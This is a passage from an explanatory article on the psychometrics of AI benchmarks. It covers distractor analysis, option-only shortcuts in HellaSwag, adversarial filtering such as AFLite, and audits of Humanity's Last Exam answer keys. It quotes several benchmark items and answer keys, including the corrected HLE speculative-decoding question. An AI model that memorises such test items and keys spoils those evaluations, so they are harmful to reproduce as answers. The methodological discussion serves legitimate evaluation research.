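| 1:50 | 5 | 1 |
| 2:50 (key) | 1 | 3 |
| 3:50 | 0 | 1 |

Counts alone can't distinguish a lure from a wrong answer key. If the setter of the original puzzle had forgotten the clock change and recorded 2:50, every number in this table would be the same. An item-total correlation is negative in both cases, so it doesn't help either.

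To settle the matter, someone has to work out the answer without seeing the key. For clock arithmetic, a short program would do. Rewording the item also helps. If the strong models switch to 2:50 once the Friday puzzle states that the clocks don't change that night, a lure had misled them. If the key is wrong, clearer wording won't change their answer. If the item is ambiguous, the strong models should stop splitting between answers once the puzzle says that the destination changes its clocks too.

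Agreement among six models is fairly weak evidence. If all six guessed at random among four options, at least five would choose the same one about 2% of the time, or on roughly 19 items in a test of 1,000. Models trained on similar text also share mistakes, so they will agree more often than that. *ADAGE* measures this as the share of wrong answers to each item that went to the most popular distractor. The share is 1 if every model that erred chose the same distractor and 0.33 if they spread evenly over three. Models that erred did tend to converge. But the measure needs a baseline that depends on how many models erred, because two models choosing at random among three distractors would average 0.67.

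### A curve for every option

The psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published a formula for these choice rates in 1972, the nominal response model. Each option *k* gets a slope *a*ₖ and an intercept *c*ₖ, and a model of ability θ chooses it with probability

P(*k*) = exp(*a*ₖθ + *c*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼθ + *c*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options. Adding the same number to every slope, or to every intercept, changes nothing, so researchers usually make each set add up to zero. With only two options, the formula reduces to the two-parameter curve for right and wrong answers, with a discrimination equal to the difference between the two slopes.

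For the original train puzzle, suppose 1:50 has a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −0.5, 2:50 has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1, and each of the other options has a slope of −1 and an intercept of −0.25.

| Ability θ | 12:50 | 1:50 (key) | 2:50 | 3:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 46% | 0.2% | 8% | 46% |
| 0 | 16% | 12% | 56% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 62% | 37% | 0.5% |

The ablest models always choose the option with the largest slope most often. An option with a middling slope can become more popular and then less popular as ability rises, as 2:50 does here. Models choose 2:50 when they can add up the hours but can't yet handle the clock change. In a panel whose abilities run from −2 to 0, this option would look like a lure, because its share rises from 8% to 56%. Adding stronger models would show that it is an ordinary distractor in a hard item. This matters for adversarial tests because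 even the best models in the panel may be below the ability level at which the key becomes the most common answer.

The formula doesn't use the answer key, so it can be used to check the key. If the option with the largest slope isn't the one the setter recorded as correct, someone should look at the item. But a four-option item has six free parameters, three times as many as in the two-parameter model, and twelve answers are too few to estimate them precisely.

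Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, studied a much larger panel of 189 language models, using 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. They extended Bock's formula with terms for how sharply each model's choices follow its preferences, which positions it favours and what it falls back on when an item is hard. Knowing which distractor a model chose gave 101% more information than knowing only whether it was right. Ability estimates based on wrong answers alone ranked the models in almost the same order as the full data did, with a correlation of 0.943.

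These results suggest that a test can rank models even when they get most of it wrong. But the ability it ranks them on is whatever the benchmarks mostly reward, and models that use the same trick may also give the same wrong answers.

### Answering without the question

A question writer's habits can show in the answer options. The correct option may be longer or better written than the others, for instance, and a model can use that difference to choose it without solving the problem. The direct test is to show models only the options and see whether they still beat chance.

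In *HellaSwag* (2019), the best-known case, a model reads the start of a short passage from a video description or a WikiHow article and chooses one of four endings. One is the original ending, and a language model wrote the other three. The wrong endings are meant to stay on topic but seem absurd or incorrect to people, such as advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) examined all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's public validation set in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (first titled *What the HellaSwag?*). They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for faults and checked a sample of its judgements against those of two people. The model found bad grammar or typos in the wrong endings of 69% of items, but in only 24% of correct endings. In 85% of items, at least one wrong ending was implausible on its own, such as a sentence about improving a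 car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". In 8% of items, more than one ending was correct, and in 1%, an ending marked wrong was better than the one marked correct.

The researchers then removed the passage and gave ten models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. This overlap is less damaging than it seems, because the models' accuracy alone would produce much of it. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 84% with the passage and 62% without it. Two unrelated sets of answers with those scores would agree on about 54% of items, and Qwen's agreed on 71%. Its 62% score without the passage is more damaging, since guessing would give 25%.

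Without seeing the passage, all ten models chose the correct ending on 18% of items, whereas ten independent guessers would all be right on about one item in a million. All ten models were wrong on another 25% of items, compared with 6% for independent guessers. The models seem to share preferences among the endings, and those preferences are sometimes wrong.

Length is one of the cues. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest and 59% otherwise. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, which picks the ending with the highest average probability per token. This tends to favor longer endings, because more of their tokens have earlier words that make them predictable. Chizhov and colleagues tried two other ways of adjusting for length, but the scores still depended on it.

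Song and Park ran a similar test on four benchmarks, using 1,000 items from each and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They masked every token of the question and left the options unchanged. The last column below shows what share of the models' advantage over guessing remained.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with question | Accuracy without it | Advantage that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% | 68% |
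| ARC (school science) | 91.4% | 40.5% | 23% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% | 21% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% | 3% |

HellaSwag stands out, but a model can also do well on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, without seeing the questions. Chizhov and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B scored 77% without them and 86% with them. On Winogrande, whose options are single words, it scored 50% without the question, the same as guessing.

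A model that scores well without seeing the question may be using knowledge of the subject rather than exploiting a quirk. If three of the four options are false whatever the question is, it can find the fourth by elimination. A high score is more suspicious when the options are badly written or when one family of models does much better than others of equal ability.

Models can write wrong options that reveal little about the right answer. In *SciCustom*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned scientific questions with known answers into multiple-choice items by having a model write the wrong options. They gave 500 of these items to Claude Opus 4.6 with a simplified question and no supporting context, and it got 22% right, close to chance. However, not all the items were sound. Three master's students in chemistry reviewed a separate sample of 50 and gave the items an average correctness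 score of 0.92 out of 1.

### Swapping the distractors

Song and Park tested what the distractors contribute by replacing every wrong option with a city name. Accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7% on the four benchmarks, so nearly all the models' errors had depended on the original distractors. They reviewed 30 items that models still got wrong. In 21 of them, the swap caused the error, often because the question asked which option did *not* fit a description, and the city names didn't fit it either. The other nine had possible faults, including three wrong answer keys and three ambiguous passages.

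This test misses most wrong keys because a wrong key can still be the only option that fits the question. If the train puzzle's key is 3:50 and the other options are Lima, Oslo and Cairo, every model will choose 3:50 and the item will pass. Experts had already reviewed 373 of the MMLU items and found nine flawed. The swap flagged two of the nine and none of the sound items. Adding a model that looked for unclear questions and options raised the number found to four, with seven false alarms.

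A less drastic swap replaces one setter's distractors with another's. If a model's score drops sharply relative to other models of equal ability, the model was probably relying on something in the original options. The replacements should come from a different family of models. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), several models wrote new distractors for existing questions, and the Qwen models' distractors resembled one another more than they resembled those of other models.

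*From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) compares plausible distractors with random ones. One question asks which European country was the first to abolish the death penalty, with Norway marked as correct. A Llama model wrote the plausible distractors, which were Germany, Italy and Poland. The random ones, "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", came from other questions.

They ranked eight models on both versions and compared the rankings with those from free-form answers. On school maths problems the correlation was 0.90 with either kind of distractor. On trivia it was 0.90 with the plausible distractors and 1.00 with the random ones. Even random distractors can preserve a ranking, at least for models like these, which had one to seven billion parameters and included unfinished versions from early in training. The results provide little evidence about whether distractors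 matter among leading models, nearly all of which would reject "Ballet".

Mixing distractors from two sources in the same item allows a more direct comparison. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark of nonverbal social reasoning in early childhood, has 896 questions that each have one human-written distractor and two written by a model. Seventeen models made 7,645 errors on these questions. If the distractors were equally attractive, the human-written one would have drawn a third of the errors, but it drew 22%, against about 39% for each of the model-written ones.

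The model-written distractors may be better, or some may be partly correct, and the counts don't show which. The researchers also checked whether models from the setter's family, Qwen, recognised and avoided the generated options. If Qwen models had done so, the human-written distractor would have drawn a larger share of their errors than of other models'. It drew 21.0% of Qwen models' errors and 22.9% of other models', so there was no sign of avoidance.

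### Models as stand-ins for people

Distractor analysis was designed for human test takers, and collecting their answers is slow and expensive. If models made the same mistakes as people, test writers could try out a test on a panel of models first.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested this on English reading items from Cambridge exams. They used 42 models, each with four prompts. One prompt assigned no role, and the other three told the model to act as a weak, average or good student. For 502 items, they knew how often real students had chosen each option.

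How often the models chose a distractor correlated at 0.315 with how often students chose it. The distractor the models chose most often was also the students' most common choice on 54% of items, compared with 35% for a random pick. But the correlation was only 0.086 for distractor discrimination, which measures how the choice of a distractor varies with ability. The models' choices gave some indication of which distractors would be popular, but almost none of which students would choose them, the information that the four patterns above depend on.

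The role prompts did not reproduce a range of abilities. On average, models scored just 0.56 percentage points higher when told to be good students than when told to be weak ones, and only 8 of the 42 models had scores that followed the expected order across the three roles.

Asking models to judge items directly works no better. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) presents 1.7 million answers from 5,000 school students to about 3,400 maths problems. The researchers asked four models which of two problems better separated strong students from weak ones. The best model was right 46.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Models identified the most popular wrong option 47.9% of the time, against 35.8% by chance, but were 15 points worse than chance at identifying the least popular one.

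Chen and colleagues' data suggest one reason why a model might do worse than chance at predicting discrimination. In the Cambridge exams, harder items tended to discriminate less. When the researchers asked the 42 models to predict discrimination directly, 19 made predictions that correlated negatively with the real values. On average, those 19 predicted higher discrimination for longer passages and, to a lesser extent, for harder items. A similar rule of thumb could have misled the models on the maths problems, although Worden and colleagues didn't test this.

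Researchers can also test model-written distractors on people. Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Classroom*, gave 124 Portuguese reading items to 284 primary school pupils and collected about 45 answers per item. Teachers and publishing staff had already removed items with unclear wording or no single correct answer. People wrote 33 of the 124 items, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 wrote 33 each, and a smaller model wrote the questions for the other 25, with Gemma 2 writing the options.

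The researchers counted the items in which pupils chose every wrong answer at least once. For those items, they compared pupils of low, medium and high ability and applied three rules. The high-ability group must choose the correct answer more often than any wrong one. The share of pupils choosing the correct answer must rise from each ability group to the next, and the share choosing each wrong answer must fall.

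| Setter | Pupils used all three distractors | Of those, passed all three rules |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19 of 33 | 6 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 33 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemma 2 | 17 of 33 | 4 of 17 |
| Two-step method | 9 of 25 | 2 of 9 |

The human-written items did best, but the differences are small for so few items. Average discrimination ranged from 0.34 for the two-step method to 0.41 for the human-written items, and the differences weren't statistically significant either. Most of the human-written items failed the rules too. Nearly all the failures came from the rule about distractors, which an item can break if a single able pupil makes an unusual choice. With 45 pupils, the rules are too strict to identify bad items.

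These results mean that agreement among models can't show how people would read an item. They don't count against using a panel of models to study a test for models, since the panel members are then the test takers.

### When there are no options

Many adversarial tests ask for a free-form answer, such as a number or a short phrase, so there are no distractors to count. The researcher can instead group the wrong answers that mean the same thing and treat each group as an option.

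The first step is to put the answers into a common form, so that "1:50 a.m.", "01:50" and "ten to two in the morning" count as the same answer. This can expose grading errors, because a large group of "wrong" answers may turn out to be equivalent to the key, as in the physics item where an automatic grader rejected a rearranged formula. The next step is to compare strong and weak models as before. If most of the strong models give the same wrong answer, someone should check the key and look for a lure. If they split between the key and another answer, the question may be ambiguous.

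Agreement on a wrong answer is stronger evidence of a shared mistake in open-ended questions than in multiple-choice ones. Two models that choose at random among three distractors will agree a third of the time, but two models are unlikely to come up with the same wrong number by chance. One problem in Worden and colleagues' data asks how many batches of spice mix 9 cups of chili powder will make if each batch needs ¾ of a cup. The answer is 12, but one student wrote 27, which is 9 × 3. If several models wrote 27, they probably made the same mistake with the fraction.

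The groups may look quite different from the distractors a setter would have written. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, compared the two formats on 346 questions. In the first, a model failed if it gave a distractor a higher probability than the true answer. In the second, it wrote its own answer and failed if a judge preferred a distractor. Distractors that people had marked in advance as partly valid were strong in both formats, and beat the models about two-thirds of the time in the first. Some other kinds, including those taken from other historical sources, were hard to reject in the first format but rarely beat a model's own answer in the second.

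Long wrong answers are harder to group by error. Two failed proofs may contain the same mistake in different notation, or reach the same false conclusion through different reasoning. Researchers can have a model sort the answers, but a model from the same family as the one that wrote the questions may overlook the same errors. A person should at least read a few answers from each of the largest groups before concluding that the answers in a group share one mistake.

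## Tests filtered or written to defeat a chosen model

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers built a series of language tests to defeat particular models. For SWAG (2018), HellaSwag (2019) and WinoGrande (2020), they filtered out material that was easy for a target model. For ANLI and AdversarialQA, both from 2020, people wrote items while a model tried to answer them. The targets were tiny by current standards, and a score on one of these tests is weak evidence about a frontier model today. The tests are still useful for studying adversarial construction, because researchers could repeat the process with a different target and see what changed. Later tests used the same method, but some, such as Humanity's Last Exam, took their questions from academic experts and used several targets at once.

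### How AFLite removes easy items

AFLite, the filter used to build WinoGrande, measures how easily a much simpler classifier can predict the right answer to an item from the target model's internal representation of it. This representation is a long list of numbers that the target computes from the item's text. AFLite does not use the target's own answers. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure.

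The builder trains the target on a small part of the data, sets that part aside, and uses the target to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. The builder then randomly splits these items into two groups, many times over. For each split, a weak classifier learns to predict the key from the numbers in one group, then predicts the keys in the other. An item's predictability score is the share of predictions for it that were right. If 40 classifiers made a prediction for an item and 36 were right, its score is 0.9. In each round, the filter removes the highest-scoring items that reach a threshold, up to a fixed limit, then repeats the splitting and scoring on the items left. It stops when too few items reach the threshold to fill that limit, or when the set has shrunk to the planned size.

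The filter is meant to remove items with a giveaway. If every clock puzzle with a certain key also contained the word "back", a weak classifier would learn the pattern, and the filter would remove those puzzles. But a target trained on clock puzzles may also have learned clock arithmetic. Its numbers would then contain the answer because it had computed it, and the filter would remove those items too. The remaining items may lack a giveaway, be beyond the target's ability, or have a wrong key that no pattern predicts.

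### What happened when the target changed

Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite to filter only test items so they could study how the choice of target model affects a test. They trained the classifiers on training items alone and removed every test item above the threshold, however many there were. The first round usually removed more than half of the test items.

They ran this filter on four datasets, using 18 target models from families such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. The researchers then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on each filtered set and averaged the results over several runs.

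Stronger targets generally produced tests that were harder for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest target, a large DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, possibly because the models had not yet mastered those tasks and the weak classifiers found fewer easy items. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the targets got stronger.

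The models' ranking also depended on the target, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering may produce a test that can't compare models reliably, or that the surviving items may be so hard that most models are close to guessing and a few lucky answers are enough to reorder them.

Arithmetic supports the second reading for MNLI. With eighteen models spread between 35% and 45%, neighbouring scores are about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items survive the filter, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of neighbouring models is close to random. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed well above chance.

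Noise can't explain everything, though. Phang and colleagues also checked how each model's rank changed when the test was filtered against a target built from the same pretrained model. Noise alone would move models in the middle of the ranking up about as often as down, but nearly all fell, typically by several places, and none rose. A target's score therefore exaggerates how hard a filtered test is, and the researchers advise against using it to measure difficulty.

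They also checked how much people agreed on the surviving items. Each MNLI and SNLI test item has labels from five people, at least three of whom had to agree on the correct label. Agreement was high among the items that the filter removed in its first round, whichever target model it used. Agreement was lower among the items it kept, and fell further as the target models got stronger. These items may be ambiguous, mislabelled, or difficult enough for careless people to get wrong.

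In the middle case, the answer key is partly luck. If 60% of people would choose one label and 40% another, a new group of five would give the second label a majority 32% of the time. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models on how well they predict the split. They also suggest filtering with several target models at once. That might spread the handicap more evenly, but the filter would still favour items that people disagree about, because filtering with each target they tried did so.

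### Questions that people wrote against a model

A person who writes against a live model can look for its weaknesses directly. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used this method to build AdversarialQA, a reading comprehension test in which the answer is always a phrase from the passage. Workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The model then gave its own answer. If the two answers shared enough words, the question had not beaten the model and the worker had to try again. The instructions warned that the AI was "quite smart" and told workers to avoid reusing words from the paragraph. Workers earned $2 per task, which called for up to five questions that beat the model and took between 9 and 12 minutes on average.

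Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions written to defeat each of three increasingly strong models. They checked the validation and test questions by having three more people answer each one, and counted a question as answerable if at least one of them matched the writer's answer.

| Target | Attempts that beat the target | Questions that someone else could answer | Another person's score on the test (F1, out of 100) |
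|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59% | 88% | 78.5 |
| BERT-Large | 47% | 85% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 44% | 83% | 73.7 |

The share of questions that nobody else could answer rose from 12% to 17% as the target model got stronger. We would expect this if choosing questions that the model fails tends to collect flawed ones, but some of these questions were probably sound and just too hard for three non-experts. Bartolo and colleagues dropped them all from the validation and test sets, accepting that they would lose some valid questions.

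Other evidence suggests that the questions required more of a model than ordinary ones. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 2.0 words for questions written against RoBERTa, compared with 3.0 in SQuAD, the standard test on which the targets had trained, so a model could rely less on matching words. The questions also more often required background knowledge or combining several facts.

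Most of this difficulty doesn't seem to have been specific to one target model. Bartolo and colleagues tested RoBERTa on questions it couldn't answer after training on SQuAD. Its score on these rose to 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa, and to 39.9 after training on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model with a different design. If writers had mainly exploited RoBERTa's peculiarities, the questions aimed at BiDAF should have helped much less.

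The results on ANLI are less reassuring. Its writers worked in three rounds, with immediate feedback and a reward for items that the model got wrong. The target model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the other two, where it had also trained on items from earlier rounds. Phang and colleagues later tested models that had trained only on MNLI and SNLI. About half of them scored at chance on the first round, and nearly all did on the second and third. On those two rounds, the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it.

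Random guessing would get about a third of the items right. RoBERTa-Large scored lower than that, so it must have been making systematic mistakes. The copy that Phang and colleagues tested had different training data from the one the writers had faced, so the mistakes the writers selected for seem to come from the base model. The below-chance score doesn't mean that RoBERTa-Large was worse at inference than the models that scored at chance. But stronger models outside its family did better, so many of the items must have had keyed answers that a capable model could find.

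Training on similar items removed much of the difficulty. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) included ANLI's own training items in RoBERTa-Large's training data, and the model then scored 51% over all three rounds. That score can't show whether the model became better at inference or learned the habits of ANLI's writers.

Phang and colleagues found a similar but milder pattern on AdversarialQA, where all models scored lower on questions written to defeat stronger targets. They drew only cautious conclusions about human-written tests because they tested only two of the targets, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large.

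### Whether these tests separated the best models

Vania and colleagues searched 29 English datasets for the tests that best separate strong models. They saved 18 models at five points each in training, which gave 90 versions of very different strengths. They then fitted the three-parameter formula to all the items together, so each version had a single ability value for the whole collection.

To find items that could still separate the best models, they defined a headroom score, which is the slope of an item's success curve at the ability of the best model in the panel. With the symbols used earlier, and θ\* for that model's ability, the score is

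(1 − *c*) · *a* · *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ\* − *b*))).

With *a* = 1 and no guessing floor, this score equals the item's information, so it falls as the item's difficulty moves away from the best model's ability in either direction. A low score can mean the item is too easy for the best model or far too hard for it.

Vania and colleagues compared the datasets by the headroom score at the 75th percentile of their items. Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO scored highest, and SNLI and MNLI were among the lowest. HellaSwag is a filtered set, and people wrote Quoref's questions with a model in the loop, so adversarially built datasets can discriminate well among strong models.

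By contrast, most items in WinoGrande, another filtered set, were hard for every model in the panel. RoBERTa-Large scored 77% on it, but guessing between the two options gives 50%, and people score 94%. Cosmos QA also consisted mostly of hard items, although its builders used no adversarial procedure. Knowing that a test is adversarial is therefore not enough to predict whether it will separate the best models.

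The headroom scores depend on which models were tested, and 12 of the 18 were small variants of RoBERTa. When Vania and colleagues refitted the curves without the four strongest models, the new scores correlated at 0.955 with the originals. This is reassuring overall, but HellaSwag and Quoref were among the five datasets whose scores changed most.

A high headroom score also does not establish what an item measures. Models can pick the correct ending for many HellaSwag items without reading the passage, so their scores may differ partly because some models are better at spotting badly written text. Across the 22 datasets with human scores, headroom correlated only weakly (0.21) with the gap between human and RoBERTa-Large performance.

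### Recovering a score on ordinary items

A low score on an adversarial test says little about how a model would do on ordinary items of the same kind. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, show when it's possible to work this out. Their starting point is that accuracy is a weighted sum over levels of difficulty:

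accuracy = Σₕ *p*(*h*) · *r*(*h*).

Here *p*(*h*) is the share of items at difficulty level *h*, and *r*(*h*) is the model's success rate on them. An item's difficulty can be the average error of a group of earlier models on it. An adversarial test has a larger share of hard items, which changes *p*(*h*). If the builder draws the items at each level fairly from the original ones, *r*(*h*) stays the same, and anyone who knows the original shares can put them back into the sum.

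In this invented example, a test of clock puzzles has three levels.

| Difficulty | Share of ordinary puzzles | Share of adversarial test | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 10% | 95% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 20% |

On the adversarial test, the model scores 0.1 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 42.5%. With the same success rates and the original shares, it would score 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 80% on ordinary puzzles.

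The recovered score is less precise than a score from the same number of ordinary puzzles. If the adversarial test has 200 puzzles, only 20 are easy, yet they determine most of the recovered score. Its standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 2.8 for 200 ordinary puzzles. If the filter had removed every easy puzzle, the first row would have no success rate, and there would be no way to recover the score.

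The method fails when someone builds the items to exploit a model's weaknesses. If writers probed this model and found medium and hard puzzles that it often fails, its success rates on them might be 40% and 5%, even though it would solve 70% and 20% of ordinary puzzles that are equally hard for other models. Reweighting would then give 69.5% instead of 80%, and the adversarial results would not reveal the error.

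AdversarialQA and ANLI break the condition in this way. AFLite probably does too, at least for the target model and models related to it, because among items that are equally hard for models in general, it keeps those whose answers are hardest to predict from the target's representation.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested their method on images. They made a test harder by adding the most difficult pictures from a reserved part of the same dataset, and also trained networks on this harder, adversarial mixture. One network's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, was 77% on the original mixture and 69% on the adversarial one. Splitting the results by difficulty showed that the extra hard pictures lowered the average, but that a network trained on more of them got better at hard pictures and sometimes worse at easy ones.

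### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tested its candidate questions mainly against GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and added two more versions of o1 for questions without images. According to Phan and colleagues, a short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, since that might be a lucky guess.

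The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions defeated the models. Expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI. The current one has 2,500, and others are kept in a private set. The top 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author.

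These rewards attracted experts, but they also encouraged any question that defeated the models, whether it was hard or had a wrong answer key. The organisers relied on reviewers to catch wrong keys but didn't expect them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers also used GPT-4o to grade the models' answers, so a grading mistake could make an easy question look hard. The guidelines asked reviewers to check for such mistakes.

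HLE shows little sign of being much harder for its targets than for other models of similar strength. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%, while Grok 2, which was not a target, scored 3.0%. Using targets from several companies may have helped prevent a gap. But the comparison is weak because scores this close to zero can't differ by much, and the organisers warn against reading much into small changes near zero. The test did separate later generations of models, with GPT-5 reaching 25.3%.

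Mehrbakhsh and colleagues' reweighting can't turn these scores into a success rate on graduate-level questions in general, because contributors wrote the questions to defeat models and the organisers didn't draw them as a fair sample from any original collection.

### Errors in the exam's answer key

The research organisation FutureHouse published the best-known outside audit of HLE in 2025. It used human review and AI analysis to compare the benchmark's biology and chemistry answers with the published literature, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

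Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. Before the release, they had asked experts to review 200 questions, fixed or removed questions with similar problems, and then reviewed another 200. Their final estimate of expert disagreement was 15.4%. After the FutureHouse audit, they organised a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

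Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts it takes to declare a question faulty. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. They also note that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

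The point about obscure papers is a good reason to use several reviewers and let the question writer respond. The point about unpublished experience is a less convincing defence of a test. A question based on such experience may well be sound, but if only its writer can confirm the answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that disagrees is wrong.

The organisers also paid people to report errors, had students solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. They announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending.

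Zhai and colleagues produced HLE-Verified, a corrected version of the whole test. Experts checked every question and its answer key, and several models attempted each question eight times. Consistent failure by strong models could prompt another look at a question, but it didn't count as proof of an error. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs to the flawed questions, and a third group chose the final version. The repairs had to preserve what each question tested.

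Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by 29.9 points on text-only questions whose statement or answer key had changed, and by 7.8 points on the full text-only test. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up roughly 26% of that test (7.8/29.9). The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

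| Review | Questions covered | Share disputed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, final audit | Sample of 200 | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues, several experts | Biology, chemistry and health | about 18% |
| Phan and colleagues, one dissenter enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | about 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions | about 26% |

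These rates measure different things. The last one is estimated from the scores and includes questions with faulty notation as well as wrong keys, but it leaves out the 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues couldn't settle. Physicists found a far higher rate among questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had always failed, where 86 of 98 were defective, as one would expect when questions are selected because a model failed them.

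Wrong keys were the most common fault in the answers. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having one model draft words and another accept or reject them. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because small rounding differences between computer operations can make the two disagree. The corrected key is exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm's formula. The original answer could be true of some real hardware, so one might also call the question ambiguous, but a model that worked through the theory correctly would still have been marked wrong.

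The corrections raised every model's score but left the ranking on the full text-only test unchanged. Gemini 3 Pro remained first with 48%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 47% and GPT-5.2 with 43%. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, rising from 14% to 52%. If the estimate of 26% is right, there are only about 560 such questions, so a gap of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance. The errors in HLE seem to have lowered scores a lot but had little effect on the order of these seven models.

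The gains may be overstated. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they tested Qwen3-Max among other models. More importantly, models helped propose the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if plausible model answers swayed them, the new answer keys would agree with models too often, which would inflate the gains.

Models' confidence may offer another way to find flawed questions. Zhai and colleagues compared how confident models were before and after experts corrected faulty question statements. Each model's average confidence rose, by between 2 and 11 points. A question on which strong models are unusually unsure may therefore be worth rechecking, although they should also be unsure about questions that are hard but not flawed.

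Checking the discrimination of each HLE question would take many more answers than are publicly available. The Stanford AIMS Lab has published a response matrix with 19 models and 1,792 HLE questions, but only 39% of its cells contain a result, which is about seven answers per question. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models to find flawed items.

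## How well model-written items separate other models

Academics wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and models only screened them. When a model also writes the questions, the test is useful only if they separate models that did not help write them. Zheng and colleagues measured this for several question-writing models at once.

### Six setters and a panel of ten

They started from four existing tests, which cover computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want). Versions in English and Chinese, and with and without pictures, brought the total to nine. For each version they wrote a "domain card" listing its topics, typical terms and a few sample questions.

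The setters, six models from 2025, wrote new items from these cards for every version, and two more models joined them for computer science in English. The prompt set the number of items for each topic, in each format and at each of five levels of difficulty. It also set how many should be adversarial, which it described as "harder / edge-case but still precise and unambiguous". The setters had no target model and no access to any model's results on their items, so an item counts as adversarial here only because its setter wrote it as one.

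A panel of ten models, or twelve for computer science in English, answered the items. Software graded the answers it could check exactly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the other 22%. A filter removed items that broke the required format, that had no gradable answer, or that another model judged ambiguous, ill posed or given a wrong answer key, leaving 14,893 of 16,669 items.

| Setter | Items rejected | Mean discrimination | Items with negative discrimination | Average share of right answers |
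|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 81% |

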